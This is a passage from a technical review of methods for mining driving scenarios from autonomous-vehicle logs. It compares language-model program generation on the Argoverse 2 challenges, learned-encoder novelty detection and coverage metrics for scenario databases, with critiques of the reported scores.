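A vision-language model takes both images and text, so it might seem possible to skip the program and let such a model look for the scenario itself. Davidson and colleagues tried several versions of this on the 2025 test:

| Method | HOTA-Temporal | Timestamp balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Return every annotated track | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| Detect the described object in each image and convert it to 3D | 4.0 | 49.3 |
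| Compare cropped images of each road user with the description | 17.2 | 51.1 |
| Keep every road user of the right category | 19.2 | 55.0 |
| Caption each road user, then compare captions with the description | 20.2 | 57.1 |
| Give GPT-5 the tracks and map as files | 37.2 | 62.3 |
| RefProg | 50.1 | 74.6 |
| RefProg with annotated tracks | 64.8 | 80.7 |

The image-based methods did about as well as, or worse than, simply keeping every car whenever the query mentions a car. A cropped image shows one road user at one moment, without the neighbouring vehicles or the movement that defines a lane change. The detector in the second row, GroundingDINO, was trained on images that always contained the described object, so it tends to draw a box even when the object is absent. These results apply to models from 2025 or earlier, and none of the methods gave a model the whole clip as input.

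GPT-5, from OpenAI, wrote its own code to read the tracks, without receiving any images, and did much better than the image methods. RefProg added prepared functions and scored 13 points higher, but it also used a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the functions may not account for the whole difference.

The last two rows separate tracking errors from errors in the programs. Replacing the automatic tracks with annotated ones raised RefProg's score by 14.7 points. The score was still 35 points short of perfect, and most of that gap must come from the programs.

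### Why the 2026 scores are lower

The organisers ran a challenge on this benchmark in 2025 and again in 2026. *Technical Report for Argoverse2 Scenario Mining Challenges on Iterative Error Correction* (Chen and Greer, 2025) reported a HOTA-Temporal of 52.37 in the 2025 challenge. AutoMine, which Cao and colleagues at the carmaker Xiaomi entered in 2026, scored 36.38 and came third, but it came first on timestamp balanced accuracy with 77.21.

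These scores come from different tests. According to the *RefAV* code repository, the organisers raised the number of visual events from 120 to 600 for 2026. They also paired every description with both logs where the scenario occurs and logs where it does not. Visual events are hard for programs that only read tracks, and the additional negative logs penalise programs that return too much. The organisers did not measure the two effects separately.

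Two older systems appear on both leaderboards. Deng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge*, reproduce the 2026 table with both of them in it as official baselines:

| System | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| RefProg | 50.1 | 26.3 |
| SM-Agent, the 2025 winner | 53.4 | 23.3 |
| Chen and Greer's 2025 entry | 52.4 | – |
| AutoMine | – | 36.4 |
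| HYU_OASIS, the 2026 winner | – | 38.5 |

RefProg's score almost halved. There was a similar drop on the validation logs, which teams use for development. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and tracks from the same tracker, the basic method scored 43.34 in Chen and Greer's 2025 experiments and 21.32 in Cao and colleagues' 2026 experiments.

Comparing each entry with RefProg on its own test is more informative. Chen and Greer's lead was 2.3 points and AutoMine's was 10.1, so AutoMine made the larger improvement despite its lower score. The comparison is still rough, because the organisers may have run RefProg with a different language model in 2026. Small leads are also weak evidence, since SM-Agent beat RefProg by 3.3 points on the first test and lost to it by 3 on the second.

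### Four kinds of error and what the fixes gained

The table below lists fixes whose individual effects researchers measured on the validation logs. AutoMine's results use the harder 2026 queries, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Error | Fix | HOTA-Temporal before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Program crashes | Return the error message to the model, up to five times | 43.34 → 45.53 |
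| Program has the wrong logic | Provide similar solved queries (SMc2f) | 48.30 → 51.25 |
| Program has the wrong logic | Show the model what its program returned (AutoMine) | 31.46 → 33.96 |
| Model misreads the wording | Rephrase the query without changing its meaning (AutoMine) | 33.96 → 34.99 |
| Spatial relation is reversed | Explain the order of the arguments | 45.53 → 46.71 |
| Tracks are broken or false | Rejoin tracks and check them against the images (AutoMine) | 22.14 → 24.04 |
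| Cue is missing from the tracks | Search the images for likely moments first (SMc2f) | 40.17 → 48.30 |
| Cue is missing from the tracks, or tracks are noisy | Add image functions and steadier track functions (AutoMine) | 24.04 → 31.46 |

Crashes are easy to detect but are a poor guide to a program's quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs crashed in 2.9% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in only 0.5%, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 4 points higher. When a program crashes, Chen and Greer's system sends the error message back to the model and asks for a corrected version. Chen and Greer edited the code by hand when five attempts failed, so their score of 52.37 is not that of a fully automatic system.

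To catch programs that run but return the wrong clips, AutoMine tries each program on some logs and summarises the results, including the categories of road user, how long they appeared and how many logs had no matches. The language model then compares this summary with the query and repairs the program. This caught missing steps, wrong categories and thresholds so strict that nothing passed. With rare events, however, an empty result may be correct, and a model that keeps loosening the program will eventually make it return clips that don't match the query.

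*SMc2f* (Chen and Greer, 2026) supplies examples instead. The system stores queries from the training logs, each paired with a program that returned exactly the right tracks. For a new query, it adds the ten examples with the most similar queries to the prompt.

Small differences in wording also matter. When AutoMine rephrases a query, its instructions forbid swaps such as "passing" for "overtaking" or "stopped" for "parked", since these can describe different events.

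**Reversed spatial relations.** Given "bicycles in front of the car", a model may write a program that finds cars with bicycles in front of them. The program returns the car instead of the bicycles, so HOTA-Temporal falls to zero, but timestamp balanced accuracy is unchanged because the times are right. Chen and Greer added a few sentences to the prompt explaining which argument is which. This improved results by 2.8 points for a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 1.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models still make this mistake. Cao and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly because it was the most reliable at ordering the arguments, but their system still had to repair reversed relations.

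To correct tracker errors, AutoMine keeps lost tracks active for a while, joins fragments that agree in place, time, category and size, and runs the tracker backwards from later frames. A vision-language model removes boxes that contain no road user. These steps raised HOTA-Track, a version of the score that does not account for when the scenario starts and ends, by 4.9 points, but raised HOTA-Temporal by only 1.9. Cao and colleagues conclude that the repair mostly extended the tracks of road users the system had already found.

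A tracker's general quality score doesn't reliably predict how useful it is for mining. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, Valeo4Cast had a higher general score (HOTA) than TransFusion, 69.2 against 63.6, but RefProg scored only 41.7 with Valeo4Cast and 48.1 with TransFusion. A developer should therefore choose a tracker by testing it on the kinds of queries they need to run.

**Cues missing from the tracks.** RefProg fails on weather and lighting because its functions can't express them. The model is also prompted to write a program even when the functions are not sufficient. A search for cars turning left in the rain can therefore return cars turning left in any weather, with no warning that the rain was ignored.

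AutoMine adds functions that query a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B, about details such as traffic lights, the road surface, a pedestrian's actions or whether something hides a road user from view. AutoMine draws a box around the road user in the full camera image, which keeps the surroundings that a crop would remove. The program calls these functions only where it needs them. These functions and steadier versions of the track functions together gave AutoMine its largest gain, 7.4 points, but Cao and colleagues did not measure the two changes separately. AutoMine judges weather from a single image per log, which is reasonable for 15 seconds but would fail on a long drive through a rain shower.

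Before the program runs, SMc2f divides each log into overlapping three-second windows and compares their images with the query using CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. It keeps the five best matches, and the program searches only the tracks in those windows. Depending on how much they overlap, the five windows cover between 7 and 15 seconds of a 15-second log. Later steps cannot recover an event outside these windows.

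The reported gain of 8.1 points from this filter may be too high. SMc2f reports a baseline score of 40.17, but Chen and Greer's own 2025 report gives 43.34 for the baseline with the same language model. The filter's gain over that score is about 5 points. The complete SMc2f system, which adds a learned comparison of tracks with descriptions, scored 53.12 on the older validation queries, so its score cannot be compared with AutoMine's 36.38 either.

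Deng and colleagues put the image check last. A vision-language model looks at the frames and answers whether the described event happens. If it answers "no", the system deletes everything the program found in that log for that query. Deng and colleagues do not report how much this step improved the score. Their full system scored 27.91, 1.6 points above RefProg. A wrong "no" removes a correct result completely, so for rare dangerous events, sending rejected clips to a reviewer would be safer.

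**Speed.** On one graphics processor, SMc2f took 24.4 seconds to run one query on one log, while its baseline took 42.7 seconds. At that rate, SMc2f would need about 68 days to run one query over 1,000 hours of driving cut into 15-second logs. A fleet operator can reduce this time by writing the program once, computing common labels in advance and running many logs in parallel. Functions that call a vision-language model remain slow, so the program should apply them only after the faster track conditions have removed most of the data.

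### Searching for causes

Chen and Greer give the example of a truck that cuts off a car and causes it to brake hard. A program can search for a truck changing lanes shortly before a nearby car brakes hard. A match establishes the order of events but not the cause, since the car may have braked for a red light.

NVIDIA's *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge* tests searches of this kind, with about 2,000 queries on more than 600 videos. A system ranks the videos for each query. If four videos match, for example, the main score is the share of those four that appear in the first four places. The test doesn't require tracks of the road users. NVIDIA plans to give participants the results on 29 November 2026, so it is too early to say how well current systems distinguish a cause from a coincidence.

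### Auditing a language-based search on one's own logs

The queries for an audit should come from safety engineers who have not seen the list of functions. Otherwise the test repeats RefAV's main weakness, that nearly every query has a matching program. Some queries should need visual cues, and some should be impossible for the system to express. The system should refuse the impossible ones, and any clips it returns for them are errors.

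For each query, reviewers need labelled drives in which the event happens and others in which only something similar happens. For "car following a bicyclist", a useful negative case is a bicyclist coming the other way. The developer should choose all thresholds on some of these drives and hold out the rest for testing.

Testing each program on a few invented tracks before running it on real ones takes seconds and catches reversed relations that are easy to overlook when reading the code. For example, a program for "bicycle in front of the car" should return the bicycle when it is ahead of the car and nothing when their positions are swapped. Running the same program on the automatic tracks and on a small hand-corrected set then shows how much of the remaining error comes from the tracker.

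The analyst should also phrase each query in several ways and compare the clips. If two wordings give different results, either the query is ambiguous or one of the programs is wrong. Since the model may write a different program next time, the audit record has to include the program as well as the query, the model version and the prompt.

Balanced accuracy can make a search for rare events look far more useful than it is. AutoMine's balanced accuracy for whole logs was 76.26. Suppose a system finds 76% of the logs that contain an event and correctly rejects 76% of the rest. In an archive of 100,000 logs with 100 real cases, it would return 76 of them along with almost 24,000 false results, so a reviewer would watch about 300 logs for each real case. For half the results to be real, the system would have to reject more than 99.9% of the logs without the event. An audit should therefore report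 the share of real events found and the share of returned logs that are correct, each with its sample size. As with a rule-based search, estimating the first share requires a random sample of rejected logs, which reviewers also need later to correct the counts for missed logs.

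## Finding kinds of scenario that nobody has described

Rules and plain-language queries find only scenarios that somebody thought to look for. If no engineer has imagined a van reversing down a motorway slip road, nobody will watch a clip of it unless a danger measure happens to flag it. A model can instead arrange all clips by similarity. A neural network called an encoder turns each clip into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that similar clips have vectors close together. A clustering program then groups the vectors. Large groups are common kinds of driving, and small groups and isolated clips are candidates for new kinds.

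Not every method that uses learned vectors can find new kinds of scenario. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a vehicle's internal sensor features to predict which traffic conflicts from a fixed list a clip contains, so it cannot report a kind of conflict that is missing from the list.

### Training an encoder without labels

Nobody can label unknown kinds in advance, so the encoder has to learn from unlabelled clips. A masked autoencoder does this by hiding parts of each clip and learning to fill them in. Farid, Schleede and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation*, trained one at the robotaxi company Zoox on 14 million ten-second clips. The clips contain no video, only tracks, traffic lights and map lines such as lanes and crosswalks. Training repeats four steps:

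1. The program hides random parts of the clip by setting them to zero. It hides tracks and traffic lights one moment at a time, and map lines whole, though each line's location stays visible.
2. The encoder turns the remaining data into vectors.
3. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the whole clip from the vectors.
4. The program measures the errors in the rebuilt clip and adjusts both networks to reduce them. The subject vehicle, the other tracked objects, the traffic lights and the map count equally.

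Suppose the program hides the other car at 3 s in the earlier cut-in table. At 2 s the car was at 85 m and 2.7 m left of the lane's centre line, and at 4 s it was at 135 m and 0.8 m left. The midpoint is 110 m and 1.75 m left, very close to the true 110 m and 1.7 m. Over millions of clips, the networks can fill such gaps well only if the vectors capture patterns such as how cars change lanes or that they stop at red lights.

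To group the clips, Farid and colleagues kept only the part of the encoding that describes the subject vehicle and averaged it over each clip, which left 64 numbers per clip. They argue that these numbers still reflect the surroundings, because the vehicle's motion is closely tied to nearby road users. This is plausible when the vehicle brakes for a pedestrian, but if it never reacts to the pedestrian, the clip may be grouped with ordinary straight driving.

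### How Zoox used the groups

The clusters included left turns blocked by a pedestrian or cyclist, steering around double-parked vehicles, and driving straight with nothing moving nearby. Farid and colleagues wanted to choose which recordings to re-simulate with each new software version. They trained a small additional network on 80,000 clips to predict whether re-simulating a clip would end in a collision. They used the network's output, a number between 0 and 1, as a difficulty score.

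This score is more useful as a ranking than as a probability of collision, which is how Farid and colleagues treat it. Half of the 80,000 training clips ended in a collision, compared with about one in 615 in the later test. So even if the network is perfectly calibrated on the training clips, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a collision probability of only about 1.4% in the test.

Their sampling method, DICE, adds the difficulty score to each vector, clusters the results and draws more often from clusters with a high average difficulty. To test it, they re-simulated 800,000 clips, about 50,000 miles of driving, and found 1,300 collisions. A random tenth of the clips would contain about 130 of these collisions. Taking the most difficult clips first found the most collisions for a given sample size but missed 8% of the clusters, while DICE covered all of them.

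Sampling by cluster also allows an estimate of the total number of collisions. If a cluster holds 5,000 clips and two of 500 sampled clips end in a collision, the estimate for the cluster is 20. Taking the most difficult clips first gives no clear way to make such an estimate.

The collisions were simulated, and some were false, for example because the simulated vehicle had drifted from its recorded path. The study measured how quickly collisions are found in a sample, and did not test whether any cluster held a kind of scenario new to the engineers. The results are good evidence that clusters preserve variety in a test set, but only indirect evidence that they reveal unknown kinds of scenario.

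### Defining which clips are similar

A masked autoencoder groups clips by the features that help it rebuild them, which may not be the features that matter to an engineer. Wurst's doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Domain Knowledge Guided Representation Learning for Traffic Scenarios* (2024), therefore builds a definition of similarity into the training. It uses clustering to find representative scenarios, novelty detection to find unknown ones, and danger measures such as time to collision to find critical ones.

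Wurst's first encoder works on roads without traffic. Each example is a small overhead image of a 100-metre square, with a graph of how its lanes connect. The training compares an image with one that has the same graph and one that has a different graph. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the squared distances from the first image's vector to the other two, the penalty is

max(0, α + *d*₁ − *d*₂),

where α is a chosen margin. With α = 0.5, *d*₁ = 0.5 and *d*₂ = 0.8, the penalty is 0.2, and it disappears once *d*₂ reaches 1. Two four-way roundabouts therefore end up close together even if their shapes differ. A decoder also has to rebuild the image, which keeps the shape of the road in the vector.

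A later version adds the subject vehicle's path and speed but leaves out other road users. Wurst argues that this can be enough under some conditions, because a relevant road user will change how the subject vehicle drives. That assumption fails when the vehicle does not detect a relevant road user, and the method would then treat the clip as redundant.

*Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graphs* (Mütsch, Zipfl and colleagues, 2025) instead encodes a graph of the whole traffic scenario. Its network turns a clip of any length into a single vector, so an engineer can pick one clip and retrieve the most similar ones. *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data and their Domain-Knowledge-Guided Clustering* (2026) uses domain knowledge to guide the clustering of motorway scenarios.

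High clustering scores can be misleading. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) reports a purity of 0.99 for clusters of learned vectors and 0.58 for clusters of the raw data. Purity is the share of clips that belong to the most common known type in their cluster, so it measures how well the clusters match types that people have already named. It also reaches 1 if every clip has its own cluster.

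Clips that fit no cluster well are more interesting for discovery. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) sorts scenarios into 27 clusters and reserves the last for mixed cases without a dominant pattern. Reviewers looking for new kinds of scenario could start with such a cluster.

### Setting a distance threshold

A simple novelty score is the distance from a clip's vector to the nearest vector in a reference set of familiar clips. Suppose an engineer has ten ordinary held-out clips and five clips of a vehicle driving against the traffic, which never happens in the reference set. The invented distances are:

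- Ordinary: 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6
- Wrong-way: 0.6, 1.0, 1.3, 1.9, 2.4

| Flag clips with a distance above | Wrong-way clips missed, of 5 | Ordinary clips flagged, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.7 | 3 | 0 |

The distances overlap, so no threshold avoids both errors. At these rates, a threshold of 1.2 would find 30 of the 50 wrong-way cases in a set of 100,000 clips, but would also return about 10,000 ordinary clips. A threshold of 1.7 gave no false alarms on the ten ordinary clips, but with so few clips the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The engineer needs thousands of ordinary clips to set the threshold, but can instead review the most distant clips first and continue until time runs out.

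Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random novel clip scores higher than a random ordinary one, with ties counting as half. In the example, the total is 42.5 out of 50 comparisons, so the AUC is 0.85, where 0.5 would be chance. Like balanced accuracy, the AUC does not depend on how rare the novel clips are.

A new kind of scenario can also be missed if the reference set already contains an example of it. If the set includes one unnoticed wrong-way clip, the next one looks familiar. Using the distance to the tenth-nearest clip helps until the set contains ten wrong-way clips. Wurst points out that large groups of unusual examples escape neighbour-based scores because they are close to one another, so reviewers should also look at small clusters. The search for neighbours should skip clips from the same drive.

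### Hiding a known kind of scenario

Developers can test novelty detection by treating a known kind of scenario as unknown. Wurst used 5,447 images of motorways as the reference set and about 16,500 images of rural and city roads as the hidden kinds. The table shows the average AUC for two detectors, an isolation forest and an angle-based detector. The isolation forest splits the data at random and rates an example as more unusual if fewer splits separate it from the rest. The angle-based detector checks whether an example's neighbours all lie in similar directions, as they do when the example is outside the group.

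| What the detector received | Isolation forest | Angle-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.196 | 0.700 |
| Vectors from an autoencoder | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Vectors from an autoencoder trained with road graphs | 0.917 | 0.956 |

The choice of vectors mattered more than the choice of detector. On raw pixels, the isolation forest did worse than chance because it usually rated motorways as more unusual than the hidden roads.

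The kinds were hidden only from the detectors. The encoders had trained on about 70,000 other examples, including crossings, roundabouts and single-lane roads from Ingolstadt and its surroundings, the same area as the hidden city and rural roads. The result of 0.956 therefore shows that the guided encoder separates kinds of road it has already learned, and it could be worse for a kind the encoder has never seen.

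Wurst also tested an autoencoder trained only on motorways, using its reconstruction error as the novelty score. Its AUC of 0.855 is a fairer estimate of performance on an unseen kind of scenario. The AUC was 0.981 for streets with a 5 km/h limit but only 0.763 for rural roads, which look more like motorways.

In another test, Wurst used one motorway as the reference and scored a drive that continued along it and then entered the city. Most city locations scored as unusual, and a few places on the motorway did too, such as one where an extra lane began. Such a place may be new relative to the reference data without being dangerous.

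### Unusual clips and dangerous clips

Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, searched 100 hours of European test drives for unusual six-second windows. They described each window with features such as speed change, rain, camera blur, lane keeping and collision risk. They then scored how unusual each window was with a deep isolation forest, which first transforms the data with random neural networks so that its cuts can follow more complicated shapes.

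Of the 100 highest-scoring windows, 84 matched the researchers' own rules for anomalies, compared with 65 for an ordinary isolation forest. These rules use the same features as the forest, so the agreement mostly shows that extreme values received high scores. The rules also do not separate hazards, such as poor lane keeping in severe rain, from contradictory readings, such as severe rain on a dry road, which may come from a faulty sensor. One feature divides the range of speeds in a window by the highest speed, so it reaches its maximum whenever the car stops, even at a traffic light.

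The comparison with random windows is also hard to interpret. Twelve of 100 random windows matched the rules, although the rules covered only about 2% of the data. Le and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The opposite error, missing a dangerous scene because it looks ordinary, is more serious. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether unusual internal features predict failures, mainly to provide warnings during driving. For VAD, a system that plans a path from camera images, they counted a frame as a failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's, or if it led to a collision that the human's path avoided. About 31% of 5,119 frames failed. Novelty scores predicted these failures with an AUC of 0.500 for front-camera features, which is chance, and 0.526 for a learned overhead view,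 which is barely better.

Novelty worked better for LaneSegNet, a system that draws lane maps from camera images. The best novelty score predicted large errors there with an AUC of 0.729, so the usefulness of novelty depends on the task. For VAD, a classifier that learned from past failures reached an AUC of 0.900 using only the vehicle's speed and other motion data, the driving command and the planned path. Departing from a human's path is often harmless, so these results concern planning errors more than danger. They still give little reason to use novelty in place of a measure of danger.

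*AXE* (2026) first selects clips far from the training data and then prefers those close to known failures. This should remove many unusual but harmless clips, but it favours variations on failures that engineers already know. Reviewers should therefore also spend some time on clips chosen by novelty alone, and some on dangerous clips that look ordinary.

### Checking a novelty search on fleet data

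In a fair hidden-kind check, the developer removes one known kind, such as roundabouts, from the encoder's training data, the reference set and the data used to choose the threshold. After training, the developer runs the search on held-out drives that contain roundabouts and counts how many roundabouts appear among the clips reviewers would have time to watch. Zoox's encoder took about 13 hours to train on eight graphics processors, so a large company could repeat the check for several kinds. At least one should resemble familiar traffic, because Wurst's results suggest such kinds are the hardest to find. Even a good result covers only kinds that somebody could describe well enough to remove from the data.

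Reviewers can also compare random clips with their nearest neighbours, as *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* does. If the neighbours share a camera or a city but not a traffic situation, the encoder has learned the wrong kind of similarity. Sorting the flagged clips by vehicle and date helps expose sensor faults. If most of them come from one car in one week, a dirty or misaligned camera is a more likely cause than a new kind of traffic.

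Once reviewers confirm a new kind of scenario, they can write a rule or query for it and search the whole archive. The search can find cases the novelty score missed and gives a first count of how often the scenario occurs. Clusters can also help estimate how complete a list of scenario categories is, as in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025).

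## Judging whether the collected scenarios cover the operating domain

A collection of mined scenarios can fail to cover the operational design domain (ODD) in three ways. It may lack a condition that the ODD lists, such as a cut-in during heavy rain. The recordings may contain traffic that none of the scenario categories describes. And some kinds of traffic may never have occurred near a recording vehicle. Engineers can find the first two gaps by counting, but they can only estimate the size of the third.

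*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that practitioners continuously add scenarios from road data and generators but have no established method for telling when coverage is sufficient.

### Conditions in the ODD and traffic in the data

In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024), de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp define two types of coverage. Type I compares the collected scenarios with the ODD, and type II compares them with the driving data they came from.

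For type I, the engineer draws up a table with a row for each tag, a column for each scenario category and the number of matching clips in each cell. A tag is a condition taken from the ODD, such as "truck nearby". If *N* is the number of clips in a cell and *n* the number required, then

coverage = (sum of min(*n*, *N*) over all cells) / (*n* × number of cells).

The minimum stops a surplus of common clips from making up for a shortage of rare ones.

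De Gelder's group tried this on highD, a public collection of drone recordings from six sites on German motorways. They treated almost every vehicle in turn as the subject vehicle, which gave them 109,986 short logs, and searched these for ten scenario categories, such as cut-ins and overtaking. They also used 18 tags for the type, position, speed and manoeuvres of nearby vehicles. Pairing each category with each tag gives a table of 180 cells. The cell with the fewest clips has 12, so coverage for *n* = 10 is 100%.

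For *n* = 100, nine cells fall short. They hold 288 clips in total instead of 900, and coverage is 96.6%. Eight of the nine concern lane changes by the subject vehicle while another vehicle is alongside or is also changing lanes. A safety engineer would particularly want clips of these situations, and the 96.6% average doesn't show that they are scarce, so a coverage report should list the emptiest cells. One truck's lane change can also appear in the logs of several neighbouring vehicles, so 12 clips may come from fewer than 12 events.

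A cell can also fill up with nearly identical clips. A hundred cut-ins at a gap of 40 m meet the target for *n* = 100 but reveal little about cut-ins at 10 m. Putze, de Graaff and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes*, measure the variety of a set of scenarios by the distances between its trajectories. They developed this measure for generated scenarios, but an engineer could apply it to mined clips too.

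Type II coverage has three main versions:

- Time-based coverage is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario.
- Actor-based coverage is the share of relevant road users who take part in at least one scenario.
- Actor-over-time coverage is the share of each road user's time near the subject vehicle that falls within a scenario, averaged over road users.

In an invented 60-second log, the subject vehicle follows a van for 40 seconds, until the van leaves the road. During that time, a car overtakes and is nearby for 20 seconds, but the overtaking rule matches only 6 of them. A motorcyclist rides close behind for 10 seconds and fits no category. Time-based coverage is 40/60, or 67%. Actor-based coverage is also 67%, because two of the three road users appear in a scenario. Actor-over-time coverage is the average of 100%, 30% and 0%, which is 43%. Only the actor measures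 show that the categories leave out the motorcyclist.

On highD, about 75% of the recorded moments belonged to a scenario. In the rest, no other vehicle fitted any of the ten categories, and adding a "no leading vehicle" category raised the share to 100%. Actor-based coverage reached 100% only for vehicles within 10 m ahead in the same lane, and was much lower for vehicles behind or in other lanes because few of the categories involve them.

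A high type II figure can come from categories that are too broad. For example, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" together cover every moment of every drive. De Gelder and colleagues also warn that false detections raise the figure and missed ones lower it. Adding narrow categories improves type II coverage but usually reduces type I coverage, because each new category adds a column of cells with little data. The researchers leave open what values a developer should aim for, and full type I coverage may not make sense, because some combinations, such as a cut-in on a single-lane road, hardly ever happen.

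### Scenario classes from a tree of features

The table of tags covers each condition separately, so it can't show that a collection with cut-ins in rain and cut-ins at night has none on a rainy night. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) count combinations of conditions instead. They split each drive into segments, such as one junction or the stretch of road between two junctions, and test each segment with a logical formula for every feature. Some formulas allow exceptions. For example, a segment counts as a junction if the vehicle is in one for at least 80% of the recorded moments. The combination of features that hold for a segment is its scenario class.

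With *n* independent yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ possible classes. Many of them make no sense, such as a lane change on a single-lane road. Arranging the features in a tree removes these combinations, because the program tests a feature only if the one above it holds. A small invented tree has two main branches:

- Road type, exactly one of:
  - junction, with or without a crossing pedestrian and with or without oncoming traffic
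  - multi-lane road, with or without a lane change and with or without overtaking
  - single-lane road, with or without oncoming traffic
- Weather, exactly one of dry, rain or fog

The junction allows four combinations, the multi-lane road four and the single-lane road two. A segment has only one road type, so these add up to 10 combinations. Each can occur in three kinds of weather, which gives 30 classes. Without the tree, three road types, four yes-or-no features and three kinds of weather would give 3 × 16 × 3 = 144 classes. If the logs contain 21 of the 30 classes, coverage is 70%, and the program lists the nine missing classes by removing the observed ones from the full list.

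The tree can also obscure differences between segments. This one has no branch for a pedestrian on a multi-lane road, so the program would put such a segment in the same class as one without a pedestrian.

Schallau and colleagues tested their method in the CARLA driving simulator with 100 five-minute runs on three maps. They analysed each run once from the viewpoint of every vehicle, which gave 113,767 segments and 1,104 hours of driving. The runs themselves last just over eight hours in total, so many segments show the same traffic from different cars. Coverage depended heavily on which features the tree contained:

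| Features in the tree | Share of possible classes observed |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing in various conditions | over 90% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, lanes, signs and other road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

The 100% and 26% coverage figures came from the same drives. A developer could therefore raise a coverage figure by deleting features, so the figure means little without the list of features used. More driving raises coverage slowly, because the classes are very unequal in size. In the tree that reached 48%, 15 of the 175 observed classes contained three-quarters of the segments.

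The full tree left 3,702 classes unobserved, too many for anyone to review. Schallau and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of features that never occurred together and found five. One was a yield sign in heavy traffic. This was a gap in the data, because the maps had only one junction with a yield sign, on a small side road. Another was overtaking at a red light, which a reviewer might accept as very rare. Overtaking also never coincided with a lane change, and the reviewer should check whether the rules or the division into segments are at fault. Checking pairs makes the list manageable but misses gaps that involve three or more features. For example, the data could include every pairing of rain, darkness and a crossing pedestrian but no scenario with all three.

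The simulator supplied perfect positions for all road users. On real drives, tracking errors would put some segments in the wrong class, and a few such errors can make a missing class look covered.

### The chance of missing a rare category

No count of recorded scenarios includes a category that never occurred in the recordings. Its frequency still determines how likely the developer was to miss it. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for failure rates. If a category makes up a share *p* of all scenarios, the chance that *n* independent scenarios all miss it is

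(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a category makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, a collection of 30,000 independent scenarios has about a 5% chance of missing it (0.9999^30,000). As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of recording a category that makes up a fraction *p* of scenarios takes about 3/*p* independent scenarios. Clips from the same drive are not independent, so 30,000 clips from a few hundred drives are equivalent to fewer than 30,000 independent scenarios.

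The 5% chance of a miss applies to a single category. If ten unknown categories each make up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, the chance of missing at least one of them is about 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. A 95% chance of recording all ten requires about 53,000 scenarios.

Probability theory calls this the coupon collector's problem, after someone who keeps drawing coupons until they have every kind. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, used it to decide when testing can stop. Their method has four steps:

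1. List the known categories and their frequencies.
2. Add one imaginary new category with a chosen frequency and scale the others down so that the total remains 1.
3. Simulate drawing scenarios at random until every category has appeared, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws by which 95% of the simulations had finished.

If a real collection contains that many scenarios and no new category has appeared, they conclude with 95% confidence that it contains every category more frequent than the imaginary one. This goes further than the simulation supports, because it adds only one unknown category. With ten unknown categories, as above, the chance of missing at least one is far higher than 5%.

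*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* applied the method to categories that a neural network had learned by grouping three-second clips from highD. It found that the number of categories could matter a great deal, whereas Hauer's group had found that it hardly mattered in artificial data with 15 and 45 categories. The table gives the number of scenarios required at 95% confidence, and its top row shows the result of the simple formula for a single category.

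| Known categories | New category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, formula only | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| 15, artificial | 2,991 | 29,996 | 332,544 |
| 45, artificial | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| 64, learned | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128, learned | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253, learned | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The two findings are compatible. The simulation ends when the rarest category, imaginary or known, appears. In the artificial data the imaginary category was apparently the rarest, so most results there are close to the formula's. The learned categories came from 9,841 training clips. If one of the 128 categories held a single clip, its frequency would be about 1 in 10,000, and drawing it again with 95% probability would take about 29,500 scenarios. That would explain the jump in the first column. In the last column the imaginary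 category is again much rarer than the others, and the number of categories no longer affects the result.

The training clips alone would not meet the test for a category that occurs in 1 in 10,000 clips, because 9,841 independent clips would have a 37% chance of containing no example of it.

These figures don't translate into hours on the road because the researchers made lane keeping, left lane changes and right lane changes about equally common in the data, which they aren't in traffic. They also stopped at 100,000 simulations because the planned precision would have required trillions, and they describe the results as approximate. The network assigns every clip to the nearest existing category, so it would put a new kind of scenario into an old category, and the engineer would need a separate novelty check to notice it.

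### Estimating the unseen share from categories seen once

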